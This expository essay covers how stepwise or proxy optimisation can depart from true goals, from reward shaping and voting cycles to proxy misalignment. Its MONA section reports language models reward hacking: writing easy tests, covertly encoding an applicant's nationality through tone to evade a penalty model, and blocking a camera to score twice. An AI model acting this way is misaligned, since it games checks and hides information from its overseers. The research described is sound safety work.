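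The guarantee no longer holds when items are worth more together than apart. If a lock and its key are worthless separately and worth 100 together, and a third item is worth 1, a greedy method with two picks starts with the third item and ends with a total of 1 instead of 100. Anyone relying on the 63% figure can look for an item that adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it. One such item is enough to show that the function is not submodular.

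### Repairs that help only together

Economists studied the same difficulty in the theory of the second best. An ideal market meets a list of conditions, for example that prices reflect the full cost of each product, including harm to other people. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. Correcting one fault while another remains can therefore make the overall result worse.

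Suppose a monopoly factory can sell q units at a price of 10 − q. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 5 in damage to the neighbours. Welfare, the value to buyers minus production costs and damage, is 3q − q²/2. The government can open the market to competitors, tax pollution at 5 per unit, or do both.

| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Output 4, welfare 4 | Output 1.5, welfare 3.4 |
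| Competition | Output 8, welfare −8 | Output 3, welfare 4.5 |

The monopolist restricts output to keep the price high, which also limits pollution. Introducing competition alone doubles both output and pollution damage. The tax alone cuts output that was already close to the best level. Either reform by itself lowers welfare, but the two together raise it to the maximum. A government that tried one reform at a time and kept only improvements would therefore never end the monopoly. If it instead judged progress by the number of faults corrected, it would count the first reform as progress even though welfare fell.

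Partial reform can work when faults do not affect one another, because people can correct each one separately. If the faults might interact, it is worth testing the corrections in pairs. Ten corrections form 45 pairs, compared with 1,024 possible combinations, but testing only pairs will miss interactions among three or more.

### Paying for progress

When a goal is many steps away, most steps earn no reward, so a learning system gets little feedback. Designers often add a reward for progress, but this can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each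 lap that led towards the goal.

Suppose the reward is one point for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, and each lap takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points, while six laps earn 120. The reward measures each approach correctly, but it subtracts nothing for the retreat that makes the next approach possible.

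Ng, Harada and Russell found the general remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). It is potential shaping, with its bonus F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move. For the bicycle, the potential Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises to zero on arrival. Over a run from s₀ to sₙ, with later bonuses discounted as usual, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

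The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the first and last terms. In a closed loop, sₙ = s₀, so with γ = 1 the total is zero. The bicycle now loses as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

With γ below 1, a cyclist who rides a closed loop of n steps collects a bonus of −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀), which is positive if Φ is minus the distance to the goal. For instance, with γ = 0.99, a four-step loop that starts 100 metres from the goal adds about 3.9. Circling still has no advantage, even though this positive bonus resembles the original mistake. If the cyclist never stops riding, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero (provided Φ is bounded), and the total bonus approaches −Φ(s₀), which is 100 in this example and the same as the total for riding straight to the goal.

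If a timer ends the run early, at sₙ, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the bicycle is, so it can change which policy is best. Designers can avoid this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

The choice of Φ affects how quickly the system learns. If Φ(s) is the best expected return attainable from s, then an action's reward plus γΦ(s′), averaged over the possible next states, is the best expected return after taking that action. A system can then behave optimally by looking one step ahead and choosing the action with the highest average. But calculating such a potential amounts to solving the original problem.

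A common substitute is to try an action, let some policy finish the run, and score the result. Chang and colleagues found that the choice of policy matters a great deal. They used a guide policy to help train a program to work out which word each word in a sentence depends on. When the guide chose its actions arbitrarily and finished all the trial runs, the trained program got 75.8% of words right. When the guide and the program being trained each finished about half of the runs, it got 89.4% right. With an optimal guide, the two approaches scored 90.7% and 90.5%, so sharing the runs lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. They also prove that a program trained entirely on a poor guide's completions can be worse, by any margin, than a version of itself with one decision changed.

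### Local rewards for parts of a system

The same problem arises when several components work on one task. A question-answering system might use one language model to rewrite the question, a search tool to find documents, and another model to write the answer. Running the whole system to test every change takes a lot of computation. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a local reward for each component that predicts how that component's output will affect the final result.

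They call a local reward aligned if, for every input and any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻ of the component,

r(y⁺) ≥ r(y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻].

Here R is the score of the whole system's result, and E is the average over what the later components might do with the output. If this *local–global alignment property* holds and the other components stay fixed, raising the local reward for every input cannot lower the expected overall score.

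To train the local reward, Wu and colleagues run the system up to the component, sample two outputs from it, and finish the run several times from each. They label the output with the higher average score as better and train r to rank it higher. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the r that best fits these labels has the alignment property, and the component setting that maximises r also maximises the overall score when the other components are fixed. The proof assumes that the probability of labelling one output as better is a logistic function of the difference in expected overall score. The best-fitting r is then a positive multiple of the expected overall score, so it ranks outputs in the same order.

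The theorem depends on the other components staying fixed. An update to the search tool changes which rewritten questions lead to good answers, so the old local rewards become less accurate. The method therefore retrains them on a small batch of new comparisons after each accepted update. A second theorem shows that the process converges to a component-wise maximum, a point where no change to one component alone improves the overall score. It assumes, among other things, that each component has a single best setting for any settings of the others. The two parts stuck at (0, 0) were also at a component-wise maximum. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a global maximum without further assumptions.

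The method improved all five systems tested, and Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative. Some differences are small in absolute terms. On product recommendation, accuracy rose from 21.2% without optimisation to 24.2%, or about three more correct recommendations among 99 test cases.

The local rewards agreed with the overall score on 78% of pairs on average. A general-purpose language model used to judge the same outputs agreed on 50%, which is chance level. But the definition of alignment requires agreement on every pair, so the theorem does not fully explain the results. The method also has a safeguard that does not depend on alignment. It accepts an update only if the whole system scores higher on a small validation set. Such a check is worth keeping for anyone who uses local rewards.

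### When the best result moves

The best result can also change while the goal stays the same. A shop may always want to maximise profit, but the best amount of stock changes with demand. Hallak (2026), in *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization*, asks when local measures of performance are still useful in such cases. In his model, a decision-maker chooses a point xₜ in each round before learning that round's loss function. A loss is a score with its sign reversed, so convex losses correspond to concave scores.

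*Dynamic regret* is the sum over all rounds of the difference between the loss at xₜ and the lowest loss available in that round. *Local regret* sums a measure of how far xₜ is from a point where the slope of that round's loss, adjusted for any constraints, is zero. Local regret is easier to calculate because it doesn't require finding each round's best point.

For convex losses, Hallak proves that dynamic regret is at most a constant times local regret. This is mainly because a convex loss at any point exceeds its lowest value by at most the slope there times the distance to the best point, and the size of the permitted region limits that distance. If the average local regret per round shrinks to zero, so does the average shortfall from the best result.

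A popular alternative measures the slope of the average loss over the last w rounds. Hallak shows that it provides no such guarantee, even for convex losses. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the loss alternates between Mx and −Mx for some positive M. If w is even, the average loss over the last w rounds is zero for every x, so a decision-maker who always chooses x = 0 gets a perfect score on this measure once the first w rounds have passed. But the best choice in each round has a loss of −M, so the shortfall grows by M every round.

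Every constant choice has the same total loss over two consecutive rounds, so x = 0 is as good as any other. It fails only if the standard requires the best response to each round.

No method can keep average local regret close to zero if the losses can change without limit in response to its choices. Hallak therefore limits the total change in the slopes from one round to the next. If a method keeps improving its point within each round until the slope measure falls below a chosen tolerance, its local regret is at most a constant plus the sum of those tolerances and the total change in the slopes. Average local regret then goes to zero if both totals grow more slowly than the number of rounds. When the losses are not convex, low average local regret shows only that the process stays close to points where the slope is zero, and some of these may be poor local optima.

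### Deliberate short-sightedness

Looking slightly further ahead to escape a local optimum can make the overall result worse. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two paths where maximising the next reward leads to a total of 91, but maximising the next two leads to −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other. Looking one step ahead favours the first path by 1 to −1, while looking two steps ahead favours the second by 9 to −9. Only perfect optimisation over the full length of the path always finds the best total.

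Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) limits foresight mainly because real rewards are seldom exactly right. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject, and a system that optimises over many steps can learn to do this through plans whose faults nobody detects. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

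The overseer's approval plays the same role as the potential Φ. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the best attainable future return, and a policy at least as good as an expert's if it equals the future return that expert would achieve. Adding a potential-based bonus to ordinary training, however, leaves the best policy unchanged, even if that policy is a cheat. MONA can avoid the cheat because it leaves out the later rewards and relies on what the overseer expects.

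The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The rewards checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Over ten training runs, the model trained the ordinary way learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its code did well on them but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote code that did better on the thorough tests. The starting point was artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement.

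In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A separate model penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its penalties were close to zero, but its score fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and its score did not change when the nationalities were switched.

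The penalty seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. They also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents might have learned to rig auctions, but ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

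The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the results in the first two rows below from data that Google DeepMind released, and ran the experiment in the third row himself.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
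|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues calculated exact approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, which is a generous assumption. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to perform well, but longer planning made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a planning length that gave good results without hacking. However, they knew what the hack was, and a designer who did not would find it harder to choose the length.

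Along with bad plans, MONA excludes good plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. It looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Excluding such moves in Go would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a plan that no human understands could be either a discovery or a reward hack, so excluding it may be worth the possible loss. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that the systems of the time did not need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

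The method also does not prevent a hack that needs only one step. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make steps short enough for an overseer to judge each one reliably.

The approval must also be independent of what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and scoring the outcome. The hidden use of nationality returned because the tone of the rewritten application influenced the frozen copy, even though this method seems more objective than an overseer's opinion. The researchers expect safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes, until MONA becomes the same as ordinary training.

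The low figure for learned approval matters because overseers cannot calculate exact approval for most real tasks. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent rarely completed the task. These small pilot experiments mostly used a single run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so longer runs could produce either a competent agent or one that blocks the camera.

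## Testing whether a chain of pairwise improvements adds up

Many processes have no score. A committee adopts an amendment because it beats the current text in a vote, and a developer may keep a new model because raters prefer its answers to the previous model's. Each decision compares a new version with the one before it, and nobody compares the newest version with the first.

If preferences are *transitive*, the last state in a chain of pairwise improvements is sure to beat the first. Transitivity means that whenever x is preferred to y and y to z, x is also preferred to z. If the preferences form a loop, no score can represent them, because the score would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value.

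### Majorities that leave everyone worse off

Suppose three people vote on how to share some payoffs. Each wants as much as possible for themselves, and a proposal replaces the current arrangement if two of the three vote for it.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| After vote 1 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| After vote 2 | 0 | 36 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
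| After vote 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 3 |

Two of the three people gain at every step, yet all three end up far worse off than they began. Their preferences are ordinary, and they judge each vote correctly. They end up worse off because majority rule counts how many people gain and ignores how much each person gains or loses. In the first vote, two people gain 2 each and the third loses 33.

Richard McKelvey showed that such paths are a general feature of majority voting. McKelvey (1976), *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considers policies that vary in two or more dimensions. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closer to it, which economists call Euclidean preferences. If every policy loses to some other policy by majority vote, then a chain of majority-approved moves can lead from any policy to any other.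 McKelvey (1979), *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumes only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The result then holds for almost any two points, and the chain can end at a policy that every voter likes less than some alternative.

The theorem applies only when there is no stable winner. If policies vary along a single line, there is one, because the median voter's ideal policy beats or ties with every other. In two dimensions, a stable winner has to be a median in every direction at once, which is rare. For example, there is none when three voters' ideal policies form a triangle. Any policy lies off at least one side of the triangle, and moving it straight towards that side brings it closer to the ideals of the two voters at that side's ends, who are a majority.

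This example shows how a policy can move outwards. Voters A, B and C have ideal policies (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the coordinates are changes in spending on schools and roads. Reflecting a policy in the line through two of these points keeps its distance from both points the same. A proposal just short of the reflection is slightly better for those two voters, however bad it is for the third.

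| Policy | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | B and C |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | A and B |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | A and C |
| (6.7, 6.7) | 9.48 | 7.22 | 7.22 | B and C |

After four votes, all three voters are much further from their ideals than at the start. Three more votes of the same kind lead to (10.5, 10.5). The pattern can continue forever, so majority approval of each step does not limit the deviation.

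McKelvey proved that such a path exists, but not that a real committee is likely to follow it. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found strong forces pulling towards the centre, and expect plausible voting procedures to end in the central area. Their argument uses a circle called the *yolk*. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. In the example, it is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, with a diameter of about 2.3. A single majority vote cannot increase a policy's distance from the yolk's centre by more than that diameter, so it would take at least 43 votes to get from (1, 1) to a distance of 100. Drift of this kind is therefore most likely when someone chooses the proposals with a destination in mind, or when the process runs for a very large number of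 steps.

### Money pumps

A single person can have looped preferences too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and $100. He pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. He now has the computer he started with and $97, and nothing in his preferences stops him from repeating the trades. Philosophers call him a *money pump*, and many think the example shows that such preferences are irrational.

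Alex can avoid ending up back at C with less money if he knows all three offers in advance. He can see that he would accept the last one, so accepting the second would lead to that outcome. He would rather keep B, so he refuses the second swap. But *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes another sequence of offers that defeats this reasoning. In a version with Alex, a dealer first offers to let him keep C for a dollar. If Alex refuses, the dealer offers a free swap for A, and if he refuses that, a free swap for B. Accepting any offer ends the dealing.

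Alex reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take B, because he prefers it to C. The second offer is therefore a choice between A and B, and he would take A. That makes the first offer a choice between A and paying a dollar to keep C, and he prefers to pay. He could have kept C for free by refusing all three offers. He could avoid the loss by resolving in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to it, but Gustafsson argues against using this kind of resolute choice to defend looped preferences. Looking ahead can therefore change how Alex loses money without removing the looped preferences that cause the loss.

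The obvious test is to compare each new state with the first state as well as with the previous one. Alex's first trade passes because he prefers B and $99 to C and $100, but his second fails because he prefers C and $100 to A and $98. In the example with three people, the result of the first vote passes the test, but the result of the second fails it because two of them prefer (33, 33, 33) to (0, 36, 1). The policy in the spending example also fails the test at the second vote.

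Passing the test shows only that the process has not fallen below its starting point. If Alex starts with an old computer that he likes much less than A, B or C, he could go round the loop many times, losing $3 on each lap, before he wished he had kept the old computer. A stricter rule accepts a new state only if it beats every earlier one, which prevents loops. Over 100 steps, though, that rule requires 5,050 comparisons instead of 100. Keeping a few states from different stages to compare against is a compromise that needs fewer comparisons.

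### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) devised a case in which the choice of comparison matters even more. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the difference between neighbouring settings is too small for him to feel. Each week he can stay where he is or receive $10,000 for going up one setting. He can freely try out all the settings before deciding, but once he has moved up he can never go back down.

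Each step up seems worth it, because he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. But the top setting is agonising, and once there he would give back the whole $10 million to return to zero. Quinn thought that most of us are in a similar position, for example when we like to eat but also care about our appearance. The man's preferences form a loop of 1,001 settings, and unlike Alex's they seem ordinary.

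One reply is that some of the steps are not worth taking. If the total harm exceeds the total benefit, and both are sums over the steps, then the harm must exceed the benefit on at least one step. But the man feels no difference between one setting and the next, so it is hard to say where the harm lies. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, report that Arntzenius and McCarthy imagine the man trying the settings many times in different orders and describing each experience. At one setting he might choose "moderately painful" over "slightly painful" in 3.7% of trials, and at the next setting in 4%. Such differences must appear somewhere, because if every neighbouring pair had the same figures, so would the first and last settings.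 The man should treat them as evidence of more pain, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the extra money.

If this is right, he can find the stopping point by comparing settings that are further apart. Suppose the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing 20n² dollars, but he can notice a difference only between settings at least ten apart. The best setting is 250, where he has gained $2.5 million and the pain is as bad for him as losing $1.25 million.

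| What he compares the next setting with | Where he stops | Money minus cost of pain |
|---|---|---|
| The current setting | 1,000 | −$10,000,000 |
| Setting 0 | 500 | $0 |
| The setting ten below it | 255 | $1,249,500 |

Comparing with the starting setting keeps him from ending up worse off than he began, but he can still lose everything he gained along the way. Comparing settings ten steps apart stops him close to the best point, because they are just far enough apart for him to feel the difference. The weekly trial period lets him make this comparison.

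Arntzenius and McCarthy must concede that a step can be wrong even though no single comparison reveals it. Their reply also implies that the man should refuse the money at some settings even if he were offered only that one step. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, and they add that he might care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the same setting on other occasions.

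Their other objection concerns risks that don't accumulate. Suppose each cigarette had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer and gave the same pleasure. A person who smoked 20 a day for 27 years would have about an 86% chance of getting cancer, but the next cigarette would always carry the same small risk. Standard theory therefore seems to allow this person to smoke every cigarette or none, but not to smoke a few and stop. A defender of the standard theory could accept that result, since anyone who thinks the whole series isn't worth the risk should then think the same of each cigarette. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that a person who enjoys a few cigarettes and quits is obviously rational. The dispute is therefore about whether the value of a series has to be the sum of the values of its steps.

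Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman explained why this might be rational. If the man plans to stop at setting 25 and then goes further, he has little reason to expect he will keep to any later plan, so he can expect to continue to the highest setting and regret it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person could go on to 26 and stop there, with more money and no noticeable extra pain. A supporter of planning has to concede that the exact stopping point is arbitrary and that the man, when he reaches it, would prefer to take one more step. This is a serious weakness in a theory of rational choice, but it matters much less to someone supervising a process, because a fixed limit is easy to check and stopping slightly early loses little.

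Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is to judge the series of choices as a whole. They compare the self-torturer's aim of living without much pain to writing a book. No particular minute of writing is necessary, and on any given afternoon it may be better to read one more newspaper article, but a person who always makes that choice never finishes the book. Someone with a *vague project* like this is required to do enough work overall, and is permitted to work even when something else would be more attractive. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and avoiding serious pain. He is therefore permitted to refuse the money at some point, and required to do so early enough, even though no single acceptance is a mistake.

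This explains why the number of offers matters. If researchers offer a man with mild back pain $100,000 for a single injection that makes the pain imperceptibly worse, he should accept. It also explains why memory matters. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who, at each stage, has forgotten the earlier steps and expects no more. He seems rational each time he accepts, even though he ends up in agony. A process that compares each state only with its predecessor is in the same position, so its overseers have to remember the earlier states.

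The drawback of this solution is that it gives no best stopping point and no formula for weighing the two projects. It requires only an acceptable result and leaves people to decide what is acceptable. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that it does not work for the self-torturer or extend to most vague projects. The sorites is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. Elson argues that if a vague project is only another instance of this paradox, it gives no reason to revise the standard theory of choice. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, defends another possibility, that advancing might always best satisfy the man's preferences but not always be what he ought to do.

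### Loops in model training and judging

Raters who compare a model's responses can produce loops, as voters can. Suppose the four rows in the first table are four responses to a prompt, the three people are raters, and each payoff is how useful that response is to that rater. A training process that accepts whatever most raters prefer to the current response could move from the first response to the fourth. A reward model that assigns one score to each response cannot represent the loop, so its scores must contradict at least one of the majority preferences.

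An alternative is to look for a mixture of responses that no other response beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues proposed training language models towards such a mixture. In the example, the equilibrium gives each of the first three responses a third of the time and never gives the fourth. When a randomly chosen rater compares responses, the mixture wins half the time against any of the first three and two thirds of the time against the fourth, counting ties as half a win.

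The equilibrium therefore rules out the response that is worse for everyone than the first. But a third of the time it produces (0, 36, 1), which two of the three raters like less than (33, 33, 33). Its average total payoff is about 69, compared with 99 for always giving the first response. A policy can thus be hard to beat in pairwise comparisons without being close to a fixed standard, and mixing answers does not remove a loop in the comparisons.

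Developers also use language models as judges, and if a judge's preferences form a loop, its ranking depends on which response is the baseline. If the judge follows the raters' majority and the first response is the baseline, the second wins and the third loses, so the second looks better than the third. With the second as the baseline, the third wins and the first loses. Testing every pair reveals the loop, which comparisons with a single baseline would miss.

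To measure how common loops are, evaluators can take sets of three responses, have the judge compare all three pairs in each set, and count the sets in which the verdicts form a loop. Random errors can also produce loops, so a count above zero does not prove that the judge's underlying preferences are looped. Two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are loops, so a judge that picked winners at random would produce loops in 25% of sets. A judge with a perfectly consistent ranking that made an independent error in 10% of comparisons would still produce them in 9% of sets.

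Repeating the comparisons helps separate the two causes. If the same judge makes each comparison five times and evaluators take the majority verdict, random errors produce loops in fewer than 1% of sets, while a stable loop remains. Evaluators should also swap the order in which the judge sees the two responses, because a judge that favours whichever comes first will make the same error every time.

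## Predicting when a proxy will turn against the true goal

If an evaluator's preferences contain no loops, a single score can represent them, but the score may still omit things people care about. Whether raising the score will eventually do harm depends largely on what it omits and where optimisation starts, and designers can examine both in advance.

### A model with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of attributes, s = (s₁, s₂, …), each with a minimum value bᵢ. It assumes that people want more of every attribute, so true utility U(s) rises with each one. A resource function C(s) also rises with each attribute, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so people cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. All three functions are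 continuous.

The process changes the state gradually, passes only through feasible states, and in the long run brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value. The route is otherwise unrestricted.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the proxy is the sum of these two, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

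| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best for true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A process moving from the top row to the bottom row could pass through the middle one, raising true utility by 2 and then lowering it by almost 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy in their version of the example, and true utility ended below its starting value each time.

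### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose diversity were still above its floor at the final state. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, and the process could spend those resources on revenue. This would give a feasible state with a higher proxy score, contradicting the assumption that the process ends where the proxy is highest.

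Neth points out that this proof requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it includes, but doesn't require true utility to rise with them. The theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people chose only because it used to correlate with what they want. Suppose a school cares only about understanding but rewards test scores, because pupils who understand more tend to score higher. If time spent on test technique leaves less time for understanding, maximising scores reduces understanding to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy disappears.

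The theorem alone does not show that the final state is bad. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The process lowers x to its floor and puts the remaining resources into y. This also maximises true utility, because a unit of y always adds twice as much as a unit of x.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 identifies when an incomplete proxy can lead to unlimited damage, and it relies on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will therefore eventually reach a state that either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or is worse than u. The floors are not part of this condition.

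Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* if optimising the proxy eventually takes true utility to u or below. They prove that Compactness holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy of the kind described and every attribute k that it omits, the problem is u-costly when the floor of k is low enough.

The main half of the proof resembles the proof of Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the feasible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score. If the floor of k permits, lowering k slightly from that state frees resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state with utility of at least u. The process's proxy score eventually reaches that level and stays at least that high, so its utility is below u from then on.

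Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, satisfies the condition. If the proxy is x and both attributes have a floor of 0, the process ends at about (4.25, 0), where utility is 4.25. If the floor for y is −10 instead, beauty falls by ten units while happiness rises by only about 0.07, and the process ends at about (4.32, −10), where utility is −5.68.

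### Sensitivity

To find where a proxy turns, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

An attribute's sensitivity is the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Moving a small amount of resources from an attribute the proxy omits to one it includes changes true utility by that amount multiplied by the included attribute's sensitivity minus the omitted one's. The move therefore raises true utility while the included attribute is more sensitive and lowers it once that attribute becomes less sensitive.

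In Neth's example, the sensitivity of x is 1/(2ˣ·ln 2), and the formula for y is the same with y in place of x. A process that starts at (2, 4), where it has already used all the resources, passes through these states as it raises x:

| State | Sensitivity of x | Sensitivity of y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 6 |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 6.64 |
| (4, 2) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 6 |
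| (4.25, 0) | 0.08 | 1.44 | 4.25 |

The proxy is a good guide at the start, when happiness is scarce, and a bad one near the end. Sensitivity falls as an attribute grows if people value each extra unit less or if each extra unit takes more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that a unit of any attribute always takes at least some fixed positive amount of resources. They prove that Compactness then holds if every attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero. In the example with utility x + 2y, the proxy never turns against the true goal because the sensitivities stay constant at 1 and 2.

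Sensitivities change with the state, which suggests replacing the proxy as the process moves, though that requires knowing a good deal about true utility.

### Why Compactness is too weak and too strong

Neth argues that Compactness does not separate the cases where a proxy does harm from those where it does not. With x as the proxy and both floors at 0, a process that starts at (3, 3) has resources to spare, because 2³ + 2³ is only 16. If it first raises x alone, it reaches about (3.58, 3), and true utility rises from 6 to 6.58. After that, y has to fall for x to keep rising, and true utility drops to 4.25.

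A process that starts at (2, 2) has a utility of 4. It can raise x alone as far as (4, 2), where utility is 6. Utility then falls as the process moves to the same final state, which is a gain of 0.25 from this start. Compactness holds for both starts, so it does not by itself imply that optimising the proxy leaves people worse off. The floor on y only just prevents a loss here. If y could fall to −0.3, the process from (2, 2) would end with a utility of 3.96.

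Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some value, then for any u lower than that value, the set in the condition contains every affordable state. That set is unbounded, since a state stays affordable as its attributes fall. Neth replaces x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, even though the process follows the same path and does the same kind of harm.

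Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could fairly reply that their theorem concerns unlimited losses, which are impossible by definition when the utility function has a lower limit. But a designer who wants to avoid a bad result needs a condition that also covers limited losses, and Neth offers two such conditions.

*Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, if the process settles, every omitted attribute is at its floor, so the process cannot end in a state with the highest true utility. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, where the best bargain is unlikely to give nothing to everyone the proxy leaves out.

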